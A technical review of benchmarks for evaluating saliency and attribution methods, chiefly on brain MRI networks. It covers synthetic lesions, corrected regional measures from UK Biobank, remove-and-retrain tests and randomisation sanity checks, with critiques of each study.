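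The images in XAI-TRIS contain Tetris shapes on a noisy background. In the simplest version, a T in the upper left indicates one class and an L in the lower right indicates the other. In the exclusive-or version, both shapes are always present, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. In a third version, the shapes can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations. The noise is either independent from pixel to pixel or smooth, and smooth noise turns background pixels into suppressors. Clark, Wilming and Haufe found that popular attribution methods often did no better than random maps or *edge detectors*, filters that mark sharp changes in brightness without using the network.

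PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the exclusive-or images and the moving shapes. In one exclusive-or test, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with smooth noise. Every other method's maps got worse, while PatternLocal's stayed about as good, as one would hope from a method that targets suppressors. But on moving shapes in smooth noise, PatternLocal was no better than the edge detectors and sometimes worse.

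The comparison was slightly uneven because some methods benefited more than others from tuning against the known answer. PatternLocal had four settings to tune and Integrated Gradients two, while the gradient, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation had none.

The results on the artificial lesions depend on which part of the map one counts. In the table, "distance" is the earth mover's distance, which is how far the attribution would have to move on average to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. "Outside" is the share of the attribution that lies outside the lesions. Lower is better for both. PatternLocal and LIME scored small patches of similar pixels instead of single pixels.

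| Method | Distance, whole map | Outside, whole map | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Outside, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.103 | 0.897 | 0.171 | 0.569 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Edge detector (Laplace) | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
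| Edge detector (Sobel) | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

Over the whole map, PatternLocal did worse than Integrated Gradients and even the edge detectors. When Gjølbye and colleagues counted only scores above 0.9 (the maximum is 1), PatternLocal had the smallest distance, but Integrated Gradients had a smaller share outside the lesions. That share varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Gjølbye and colleagues explain that its few highest scores were in the right place only about half the time.

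They conclude that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks, but their figures for the lesions don't support this. They suspect that the whole-map scores suffer because methods that score patches spread some attribution over many moderately important patches, and they argue that people look mainly at the highlights. That is reasonable, but judging a map by its highlights makes the result depend on the cut-off. PatternLocal's need for similar training scans probably also lowered its scores. The lesions were in random places, so few of those scans would have had one in the same patch. PatternLocal might do better with a disease that always affects the same region.

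The low scores of the other methods matter more for people who read published maps. Even Integrated Gradients, the best method over the whole map, placed 89% of its attribution outside the lesions, although the network classified more than 90% of the images correctly.

### Planted signals that stand out

An artificial lesion usually stands out in the image as well as indicating the class, so an attribution method could score well by marking whatever stands out. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) separated the two properties using photographs of cats and dogs with a translucent watermark. One set of networks was trained on images with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a shortcut for telling them apart. A second set was trained with the watermark on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and a third was trained without it.

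The networks in the first set relied on the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve was 0.92 on similar test images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The attribution maps did not reflect this reliance. Pixels in the watermarked area scored about twice the image average in all three sets, although they should have scored much higher in the first. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this score. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or uninformative during training explained only 2 to 3%.

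For some methods, the result depended on how the computer stored the image. Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had the high numbers. The networks were as accurate as before, but Gradient SHAP (a relative of Integrated Gradients) and LRP's ε rule now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. Both methods depend on the size of the input values, which probably explains why their results changed.

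The experiment used photographs rather than brain scans, and it did not include the plain gradient, which had done relatively well in Budding and colleagues' test. But the problem applies directly to lesion benchmarks in which every planted lesion is informative. Edge detectors are a partial control. Integrated Gradients beat them on the artificial lesions, so it was responding to more than edges, though perhaps only to brightness. A better control is a decoy lesion that is just as visible but equally common in both classes. The squares common to all classes in McClure and colleagues' images serve this purpose, because a correct map is blank there.

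### From planted signals to disease

How far these results apply to patients depends on how closely the planted signal resembles a disease. Oliveira and colleagues modelled their lesions on white matter hyperintensities, small areas of damage that become common with age, but they acknowledge that the distinction between round and irregular lesions has no direct physiological basis. Dementia differs more fundamentally from these benchmarks because it shrinks tissue gradually across many connected regions, and a patch with a sharp outline doesn't test whether a method can detect such shrinkage. *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning* describes a closer imitation of ageing, in which the experimenters enlarged the ventricles in real scans and used the average difference between the altered and original images as the correct answer.

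Another approach keeps the patients' own lesions and simulates only the quantity to predict. *Individualized lesion-symptom mapping using explainable artificial intelligence* describes a test on 821 patients with white matter hyperintensities. The researchers calculated an artificial cognitive score for each patient from the volume of lesions in three chosen regions. A convolutional network predicted these scores best, explaining 96% of their variation, compared with 86 to 88% for a simpler network and a support vector method, but its map was the least accurate of the three. Oliveira and colleagues found the opposite trend, so better predictions don't guarantee a better map across different types of model.

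Researchers are also making planted lesions more realistic. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) introduced two image generators that draw lesions into brain scans and change only the area the user selects. On a standard measure of image similarity, the generated scans were about as close to real ones as real healthy and diseased scans are to each other. Even with more realistic lesions, a network may use only some of them or respond to traces of the editing. Siegel and colleagues avoid editing traces by leaving the scans unaltered and choosing prediction targets that depend on a known region.

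## Real scans with a known target region

If a label measures one brain region and the rest of the brain doesn't help predict it, a good attribution map should highlight that region. Siegel and colleagues built such tasks from the structural scans of 45,760 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and trained a 3D ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with 50 layers. For most tasks, they trained on 80% of the people, used 10% to check the settings, and computed the maps on the remaining 10% (about 4,600 people).

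To test the methods that researchers actually use, they counted how often each one came up for brain imaging in two reviews of medical imaging. Grad-CAM and closely related methods accounted for 23 of 42 uses in one review and 9 of 22 in the other. LRP came second in both, with 5 and 3 uses. SmoothGrad appeared once.

### Correcting a regional measure

UK Biobank provides software-extracted measurements of brain regions from each person's scans, such as the volume of the hippocampus or the thickness of part of the cortex. These make poor labels as they stand, because regions vary together. Larger heads have larger regions, and ageing shrinks many regions at once. A network could therefore estimate the volume of the hippocampus from the size of the ventricles. If a map highlighted the ventricles, nobody could tell whether the map was wrong or the network had used them.

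To remove the shared variation, Siegel and colleagues start with a measure $m$, say the volume of the left hippocampus, and collect measures of other regions. The pool has 99 measures for targets deep in the brain and 444 for targets in the cortex, minus any from the target's own family (here, the volume and intensity of both hippocampi). *Principal component analysis* turns the pool into uncorrelated combinations $p_1, p_2, \dots$, ordered by how much of the variation between people each one accounts for. The early components describe things that affect the whole brain, such as its size. A linear regression then predicts $m$ from the first $K$ components:

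$$m = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\,p_k + r .$$

The residual $r$ is the *corrected measure*, and it becomes the network's label. For the hippocampus, $r$ measures how much larger or smaller it is than expected from the rest of that person's brain.

They chose $K$ by eye, raising it in steps of five, mapping the correlation between $r$ and every voxel, and picking the value at which the correlation was best confined to the target. The values range from 15 for the brain stem to 425 for the area of the gyrus rectus, a fold on the underside of the frontal lobe. For four of the deep targets they list between 120 and 175 components, which is more than a pool of 99 measures can yield, so either the size of the pool or the list must be wrong.

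To check that the signal was local, they then set the target region to zero in every scan and trained a new network on the masked scans. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation between people that a network explains. The last column covers the voxels significantly correlated with the corrected measure, and gives the share of them that lie inside the target or within 20 mm of it. Before correction, this share was between 6 and 42%.

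| Measure | $R^2$, original | $R^2$, corrected | $R^2$, corrected, region masked | Correlated voxels near target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, intensity | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Putamen, intensity | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Caudate, volume | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 99% |
| Lateral ventricle, volume | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Brain stem, volume | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 45% |
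| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 60% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 52% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 96% |

Without the target region, the networks could predict almost nothing, except for the brain stem. The correction worked less well for the two thickness measures, for which at least 40% of the correlated voxels were still far from the target.

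Siegel and colleagues give the mask's margin as 20 mm in one passage and 2 mm in another, so it is unclear how much tissue the mask removed. Elsewhere they say that tissue more than 2 cm from the target contains effectively no information about the label. If the margin was 20 mm, the check shows only that the signal lies within 2 cm of the target. A network could then estimate the size of the hippocampus partly from neighbouring tissue, and a map that highlighted that tissue would be correct.

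### Scoring the maps

Siegel and colleagues processed all the maps the same way before evaluating them. They took the absolute value of each voxel's score, because a voxel that lowers the predicted volume is as informative as one that raises it. They then smoothed the map with a kernel 4 mm wide and kept only the top 1% of scores. They tried five cut-offs and chose this one because it gave the best results in nearly all cases.

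They calculated *relevance mass accuracy*, the share of attribution inside the target region, using only the scores that remained. For the corrected measures, the target region includes a 2 mm margin because a structure's size shows at its edges. A map of random scores gets an accuracy equal to the region's share of the volume. Larger regions therefore score higher by chance, so the measure is best for comparing methods on the same target.

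The *true positive rate* is the share of scans in which the target is among the three highest-ranking regions of the atlas. Regions are ranked by the 99th percentile of their scores. This is a compromise between the mean, which can hide a small area of high scores in a large region, and the maximum, which depends on a single voxel. The target doesn't have to rank first because the groove beside a fold sometimes outranks the fold, and the groove may help to show where the fold ends. Ranking the regions at random would give a rate of about 2 or 3%.

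The *false positive rate* is the share of cases in which a map gives high scores to places far from the target. A score counts as a false positive if it lies outside a zone that extends 2 cm beyond the target and exceeds the 99th percentile of the scores inside that zone. A map can have a high rate on both measures if it highlights both the target and a distant place.

### Results for single regions

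The table gives the rates for eight corrected measures. For Grad-CAM, "earlier layer" means the end of the third of the network's four layer groups. The LRP column gives the range over four sets of rules.

| Target | True positives: Grad-CAM, last layer | Grad-CAM, earlier layer | SmoothGrad | False positives: LRP | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, intensity | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.11–0.45 | 0.01 |
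| Putamen, intensity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.26–0.48 | 0.01 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.84 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.41–0.72 | 0.00 |
| Insular gyrus, thickness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.04 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.63–0.86 | 0.22 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.35 | 0.05 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.02 |

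SmoothGrad found the target in at least 99% of scans. Grad-CAM's success varied widely with the target region and the layer used. At the last layer, it found the caudate in 84% of scans but never found the nearby putamen. Using the previous group of layers, which gives a finer map, raised the rate for the hippocampus from 6% to 65% but lowered the rate for the caudate to 8%. Going back further made the results worse, and at the first group the rate averaged 2.5%, about what random ranking would achieve.

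Siegel and colleagues think Grad-CAM fails because it suits photographs of objects. Objects are fairly large, and a network recognises them in its last layers by combining simpler features from earlier layers. Many features of interest in a brain scan are small, and some are simple. A white matter lesion, for example, is just a cluster of unusually bright voxels. The early layers may detect such features, but their activation maps are noisy.

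Another possible cause is Grad-CAM's final step, which sets negative totals to zero. A region whose activations lower the output would therefore disappear from the map. This suits a classifier when the user wants to see the evidence for a class, but a corrected measure can be above or below average. The step could explain why Grad-CAM found some targets in most scans and others in none. Repeating the analysis with negative totals kept would test this.

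LRP's maps had the opposite fault of showing high scores far from the target, often at the ventricles and the brain stem. For insular thickness, this happened in at least 86% of cases with every set of LRP rules. SmoothGrad's worst result was 22%, for the thickness of the postcentral gyrus. The correction left many correlations between that measure and distant areas, so some of those cases may not be errors.

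Input times gradient and DeepLIFT also did well. Siegel and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad over them on practical grounds, mainly because it doesn't need a baseline. They object that input times gradient implicitly compares the scan with zero, and that zero-intensity voxels are outside the brain or faulty. But their preprocessing subtracts 232.55 from every voxel's intensity and divides by 414.41, so a black voxel enters the network as −0.56, and an input of zero corresponds to an intensity of about 233. This weakens their objection, because the baseline is still arbitrary but isn't an empty scan.

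The comparison also leaves out occlusion, which would be slow on thousands of 3D scans per task.

### Which version of LRP failed

LRP becomes input times gradient when every layer uses the basic rule. The good results of input times gradient therefore suggest, as Siegel and colleagues also say, that the fault is in the particular LRP rules and not in passing relevance backwards.

The four rule sets that failed are standard for photographs. In the convolutional layers, two use the β rule with β = 1 and two use it with β = 0. All four use the ε rule in the last layer.

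Siegel and colleagues suggest three reasons why these rules might fail on brain scans. The rules may favour sharp edges, such as the boundary between tissue and fluid around the ventricles. They also give negative contributions less weight or none, which may help to outline an object in a photograph. But when the network predicts a number, evidence for a smaller value matters as much as evidence for a larger one. Finally, voxels with extreme intensities may get too much relevance.

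The false positive rates give some support to the last explanation. One set of each pair spreads relevance evenly over the voxels that feed each first-layer unit, whatever their intensity. These sets averaged 0.36 and 0.42, compared with 0.54 and 0.56 for their counterparts. But SmoothGrad averaged 0.04, so the intensities entering the first layer can't be the main problem.

A general tendency to highlight edges doesn't explain the failure either. In their watermark experiment, Clark and colleagues extracted the dominant pattern from each method's maps. The pattern for LRP's ε rule resembled the output of an edge detector, but so did the pattern for Integrated Gradients, and the ε rule is nearly the same as input times gradient, which did well here. If edges did cause the failure, they must have done so through something specific to the β rules.

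Better settings might improve LRP's localisation. In a benchmark from *Playing the network backward* (2026), LRP scored 0.71 for localisation with a tuned γ rule and 0.60 with the ε rule, compared with 0.55 for SmoothGrad and 0.48 for the plain gradient. The benchmark doesn't establish which rules would suit brain scans, and Siegel and colleagues have moved their analysis of LRP's settings to another manuscript.

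### The rest of the brain as a suppressor

Siegel and colleagues argue that with a corrected measure, any attribution outside the target region is an error of the attribution method. The correction itself is a reason to doubt this. Suppose the size of the target region is $l + g$, where $g$ is the part that varies with the rest of the brain and $l$ is the local part. The network sees

$$x_1 = l + g \ \text{ in the target region}, \qquad x_2 = g \ \text{ elsewhere},$$

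and has to predict $l$. As in the earlier heartbeat example, the best solution is to subtract $x_2$ from $x_1$, so the rest of the brain is a suppressor.

The masking check can't detect this. Blanking the target region leaves only $g$, which is uncorrelated with $l$, so $R^2$ falls to zero whether or not the original network used the rest of the brain.

Siegel and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that predicting a corrected measure requires this kind of context, but they argue that in medicine an attribution method should prioritize regions directly related to the target. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to learn about the brain, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, because it penalizes a map that correctly shows the network using distant tissue.

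This probably doesn't justify LRP's results. Gradient methods highlight suppressors too, so if the network had relied heavily on the ventricles, SmoothGrad should also have highlighted them. However, $g$ affects the whole brain, and a network could estimate it from very many voxels, each with a small gradient. Keeping only the top 1% of scores would remove these voxels from the map. SmoothGrad's clean maps therefore show that few distant voxels had large scores, but distant tissue as a whole could still matter a good deal. One could test this by blanking everything except the target region and retraining the network, which is the reverse of the masking check.

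### Two regions, lesions and age

Real diseases seldom affect a single region, so Siegel and colleagues added three stages that are closer to clinical use, but where it is less certain which regions the attributions should highlight.

The second stage uses two *artificial diseases*, each defined by a pair of corrected measures. In the first, a "patient" has a large gyrus rectus (above the 60th percentile) and a small caudate (at or below the 40th). In the second, a patient has a thick postcentral gyrus and a small hippocampus. Leaving out people near the middle on either measure reduced each dataset to about 29,000 people, a quarter of them patients. The networks classified 83% and 80% of people correctly, respectively, only modestly better than the 75% they would get by labeling everyone healthy.

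SmoothGrad again did well, but relevance mass accuracy treats the two regions as one target, so a map that highlighted only the caudate could get a perfect score. For a disease that damages several regions, it also matters whether the map highlights all of them.

In the third stage, the network estimated the volume of white matter lesions near the ventricles from T2-FLAIR scans, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. The reference was a software-drawn outline of each person's lesions. SmoothGrad located the lesions best, although its maps of individual people were less sharp than for the simpler targets. The label here is an ordinary volume, without the correction meant to remove ambiguity about which regions the network used. Older people tend to have both more lesions and larger ventricles, so the network could have used the ventricles as an indirect clue.

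In the last stage, a network estimates a person's age from a brain scan. The network was trained on scans of 27,513 healthy people, and maps were computed for 1,172 others. No one knows which regions such a network should use, so this stage tests whether the maps are plausible. The reference is a list of 17 regions that change with age according to earlier research. Each map ranks 101 regions, and its score is the share of the 17 listed regions that appear in its top 17.

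SmoothGrad's maps overlapped strongly with the list, but the list is easy to match. It includes most of the large structures deep in the brain, the ventricles, the brain stem, and the cerebral cortex as a whole. A map could score well just by ranking deep structures above individual folds of the cortex. Highlighting the ventricles and brain stem, where LRP produced false positives in the first stage, would count as correct.

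### The opposite ranking on photographs

To find out whether the failures were specific to brain scans, Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on 7,769 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They used a two-dimensional ResNet-50 and took the outline of the labelled object as the target region. The ranking of the methods largely reversed, and Grad-CAM and LRP did well. They conclude that the design choices in these methods suit photographs but don't transfer to brain scans.

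That is plausible, but the two tests differ in more than the type of image. The photograph network chose between classes, while most of the brain networks predicted a number. The researchers kept only positive attributions for photographs but used absolute values for brains. Both differences favour Grad-CAM and the β rules on photographs, because those methods focus on evidence for a class. DeepLIFT's baseline was also different: an average brain in the brain test and an all-zero image in the photograph test.

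The target region is also less certain for photographs, because a network may recognise a boat partly from the water, or a dog from its face alone, and no one blanked out the objects to check. A map with a smooth blob in the middle of the object gets a high score even if the network used only a small part of the object. Still, the result shows that good performance on photographs is no evidence that a method will work on brain scans. Showing that the type of image causes the difference would require training networks to predict numbers from photographs and scoring their maps in the same way as the brain maps.

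### Contradictory maps in multiple sclerosis

Networks that estimate age tend to overestimate it in people with brain diseases. The disagreement over the ventricles in multiple sclerosis, mentioned near the start, matters because we would like to know which features make these patients' brains look old.

Siegel and colleagues trained a brain-age network on T2-weighted scans and compared 142 patients to healthy people of similar age, sex, education, income and genetic background. They kept only the attributions that raised the predicted age and scaled each map to its own 99th percentile. They then tested every voxel for a difference between the groups, adjusting for age and sex.

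With LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, the area around the ventricles had higher scores in patients. A reader would conclude that the network wrongly treats the enlarged ventricles of multiple sclerosis as a sign of ageing. With SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and input times gradient, the same area had lower scores in patients, which suggests that the network has learned to discount this sign of disease. Retraining the network from a different random start did not remove the disagreement.

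The benchmark favours the second group of methods, since LRP tends to highlight the ventricles even when they are irrelevant. But each map has its own scale, so a lower score at the ventricles means only that they matter less relative to the highest-scoring voxels in the same map, not that the network discounts them. If lesions elsewhere in a patient's brain raised the predicted age a lot, scaling would lower the scores at the ventricles even if the ventricles contributed as much as before.

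SmoothGrad could also miss the ventricles if their effect on the predicted age has saturated. DeepLIFT compares the scan with an average brain and should be less prone to this error, so its agreement with SmoothGrad counts against that explanation. A direct test would be to enlarge the ventricles in a healthy person's scan and measure how much the predicted age rises.

### From corrected measures to patients

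Siegel and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the main analysis with a DenseNet-121, which connects its layers differently from the first network. Both networks are convolutional, though, and Siegel and colleagues did not test transformers, functional MRI or scans from other collections. Tests that remove voxels have also ranked attribution methods in the opposite order.

The main limitation is that a corrected measure differs from a disease. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus together with much of the surrounding tissue, and the correction removes this kind of shared change. SmoothGrad's near-perfect scores therefore come from the situation least like dementia, where the signal is confined to one region and there are no confounding changes elsewhere. Failures on this test are more informative than successes, because there is little reason to trust a method with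 a diffuse disease if it can't find the putamen when only the putamen matters.

Siegel and colleagues posted the work as a preprint in August 2025, and no journal version or published reply seems to have followed. Parts of it are unfinished, including a figure whose caption describes its numbers as placeholders. Researchers have continued to use Grad-CAM despite the warning. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), which appeared four months later, uses it by default at the last convolutional block, including for 3D brain scans. It divides those scans into 95 atlas regions and offers LRP as a supplement to Grad-CAM.

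The University of Tübingen's *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging* describes a 2026–2028 project that will use localised targets of this kind to compare attribution methods on more types of network and on patterns closer to those of real diseases.

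## Tests that remove voxels or randomise the network

Siegel and colleagues had to construct their target regions, and for most diseases no such region exists. With any trained classifier, though, researchers can test a map by deleting the voxels it scores highest, which should reduce accuracy, or by randomising the network, which should change the map.

### Deleting the highest-scoring voxels

In a *removal test*, a program ranks the voxels of each scan by attribution, replaces the top few per cent with a neutral value, and runs the trained network on the altered scans. It then repeats this with a larger share replaced. The sooner accuracy falls, the more faithful researchers judge the attribution method to be.

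Thomas and colleagues ran this test on three functional MRI datasets. For each, they tried 144 combinations of settings, kept the best 3D convolutional network, and trained it ten times from different random starts.

| Dataset | People | Mental states | Mean test accuracy (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and rejection | 58 | Heat pain, social rejection | 89.0% (86.5–91.7) |
| Movement | 44 | Left or right fingers, left or right toes, tongue | 95.6% (95.0–96.7) |
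| Viewed images | 44 | Body parts, faces, places, tools | 84.5% (81.9–86.8) |

They computed maps with nine methods, set voxels to zero from the highest-scoring down, up to half of them, and recorded the share of voxels removed when accuracy first reached chance. That share was smaller for DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LRP and input times gradient than for the gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad was therefore in the less faithful group by this test, although it was the best method for finding Siegel and colleagues' targets.

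The order was nearly reversed when Thomas and colleagues compared the maps with a voxel-by-voxel general linear model. They measured agreement by *mutual information*, which is how much can be inferred about one map's value at a voxel from the other's. Unlike correlation, this measure also counts it as agreement when a network identifies a state by reduced activity, which puts high attributions where the linear model has negative values. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM agreed best with the linear model, followed by the gradient and SmoothGrad.

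Thomas and colleagues explain the trade-off as a result of redundancy. Neighbouring voxels carry much the same information, so a network can ignore many of them, and a faithful map will leave out the ones it ignores. A general linear model marks all of these voxels, and gradient maps fall in between because they include every voxel the output responds to.

That may be right, but the removal test also favours some methods by construction. Setting a voxel to zero changes the output by roughly the voxel's value times its gradient, which is the input-times-gradient score. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps left out the voxel's value. They also used absolute values, so they mixed evidence for the correct state with evidence against it. Here is an invented linear example.

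| Voxel | Gradient | Value | Gradient × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The score for the correct state is the sum of the last column, 1.4, and the network is right when the score is positive. Deleting voxel C, which ranks first by input times gradient, lowers the score to −1.6. Deleting A and B, the top two by absolute gradient, raises it to 4. In a linear model, no other order of deletion lowers the score faster than deleting voxels in order of input times gradient. The gradient map does badly on this test because it is a local attribution and the test favours global ones, not because it is wrong.

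### Retraining after removal

As with occlusion, accuracy can also fall because the network was not trained on scans like the altered one. In the task maps, zero means no response, so a single zero is normal, but no ordinary map has half its voxels at exactly zero.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every photograph with a constant value, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information. Unfamiliar input may also explain much of a fall to chance in a removal test, which Thomas and colleagues took as a sign that the information was gone.

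Hooker and colleagues propose *remove and retrain* (ROAR). They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the result. They did this five times for each method and each share of pixels removed, and compared the accuracy with the accuracy after removing pixels at random. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random. Plain SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, although it takes more computation. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages the squares of the noisy maps and one, VarGrad, that takes their variance, did far better than random. Thomas and colleagues averaged absolute values, which is closer to the squared version, so the poor result for plain SmoothGrad may not apply to their maps.

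Some of these differences may come from the shape of the gaps left by removing pixels. Random removal leaves small gaps, and a network can infer the missing pixels from their neighbours. Removing a map's highest-scoring pixels leaves similar gaps if those pixels are scattered, but removes whole areas if they form compact blobs. The same problem would arise in brain scans, because neighbouring voxels are also alike.

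A simulation by Hooker and colleagues is meant to show why retraining is needed, but it also shows what retraining changes. Each data point has 16 inputs,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

and the label is whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $a$ are non-zero, so only four inputs carry the signal. Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked the other twelve as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed inputs in this order, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it held steady until they had removed all twelve (75%) and started on the informative four.

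They treat the early fall as an artefact. However, the disturbance $\eta$ runs through all 16 inputs, so the twelve uninformative ones are suppressors. A least-squares model gives each of them a weight proportional to $-d_i\,(a^{\top}d)$, which is zero only by coincidence, and uses them to cancel $\eta$. Removing them therefore damages that model. A retrained model can cancel $\eta$ using the four informative inputs alone, so removing the others barely affects it. In this example, the test without retraining correctly shows that the original model used the twelve inputs, and the test with retraining correctly shows that those inputs contain no signal.

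ROAR therefore reveals more about the data than about the network being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise describes ROAR as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too.

The result is harder to interpret when accuracy does not fall. If two regions carry the same information, as in the earlier example of the two hippocampi, removing one leaves accuracy unchanged with or without retraining, so correctly marking that region does not improve the map's score. Hooker and colleagues look for a sudden drop in accuracy as they remove more inputs, which would show that a whole redundant set had been removed. This works only if the map ranks every member of the set highly, and there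 is no reason to expect that when the network uses just one of them.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If the attribution maps are high at the hippocampus for patients and elsewhere for healthy people, the location of the removed pixels reveals the diagnosis even though the tissue is gone. A variant called Eval-X, described in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), trains one network on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being masked. This network has seen missing pixels during training, and their positions were unrelated to the label, but it is still not the network being explained.

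*Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applied ROAR to EEG recordings from autistic and typically developing people and compared it with random removal.

### Keeping only the highest-scoring values

A reversed version of the test keeps the top-scoring inputs and deletes the rest. Redundancy distorts the results less in this version, because keeping one of two equivalent regions is enough to preserve accuracy. Rahman, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) used this method, which they call *retain and retrain*, on resting functional MRI in *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics*.

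Rahman and colleagues reduced each recording to the activity over time of 53 brain networks and trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a recording step by step, to separate patients from healthy people. They did this for autism (569 people), schizophrenia (311) and Alzheimer's disease (372). In some runs, they first trained the model on unlabelled recordings of healthy volunteers. They then used Integrated Gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, to score every brain network at every time point. In each recording, they kept the 5% of values with the highest scores, set the others to zero, and calculated the correlations between the 53 time courses. They trained a support vector machine on those correlations.

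For all three conditions, the support vector machine classified people much better from the top 5% than from a random 5%. Pre-training often improved the result, mainly when the recurrent network was trained on few patients. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the maps identify parts of the recordings relevant to the disorders.

The random comparison is easy to beat, though. Keeping a random 5% of the values leaves them isolated and scattered over the recording, so any two time courses are almost entirely zero and seldom non-zero at the same time, which makes the estimate of their correlation poor. Rahman and colleagues attribute the random version's improvement at higher percentages to better estimates of connectivity, not to added information about the disease. A stricter control would keep the same number of values in equally compact clusters, but at randomly chosen times.

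The positions of the retained values may also reveal the first network's prediction. In schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, patients' high scores were concentrated in short periods, while those of healthy people were spread out. The pattern of zeros affects the correlations, so the support vector machine could have recovered the prediction from the pattern alone. The difference in timing can't be the whole explanation, because the maps for autism didn't show it and still did better than the random selection. Filling each person's retained positions with values from someone else's recording would show how much the positions contribute.

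### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Removal tests alter the scan. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues instead altered the network and checked whether the saliency map changed.

In their *model randomisation test*, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map after each step. They also randomised one layer at a time. In the *data randomisation test*, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a map stays the same when the network is trained on these diagnoses, it did not explain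 how the scans relate to the true ones.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of networks that classify photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, but shuffled the training labels only for the digits and the clothing. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector and hardly changed even when every weight was random.

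Adebayo and colleagues show how a network can mark edges without having learned anything. Consider a single convolutional layer with a 3 × 3 kernel $w$ and ReLUs, whose outputs are added up. Away from the image border, the gradient at pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_m w_m\,a_{p-m},$$

where $m$ runs over the nine positions inside the kernel and $a$ is 1 for units that are active and 0 for the others. In a uniform area, all the units are in the same state, so the gradient has the same value throughout. At an edge some units switch, and the value changes. This happens with random weights too. In a brain scan, the boundary between the ventricles and the surrounding tissue is such an edge.

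After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, a bird was still visible in the maps from input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when pixels were ranked by signed score, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost immediately.

Both results follow from multiplying by the input. Suppose two networks have unrelated gradients $u$ and $v$ that average to zero, independently of the image $x$. Then

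$$E[(x_i u_i)(x_i v_i)] = E[x_i^2]\,E[u_i]\,E[v_i] = 0,$$

so the signed maps are uncorrelated. But $|x_i u_i|$ and $|x_i v_i|$ both tend to be large where $|x_i|$ is large, and both are zero where $x_i$ is zero. To the eye, each map looks like the image.

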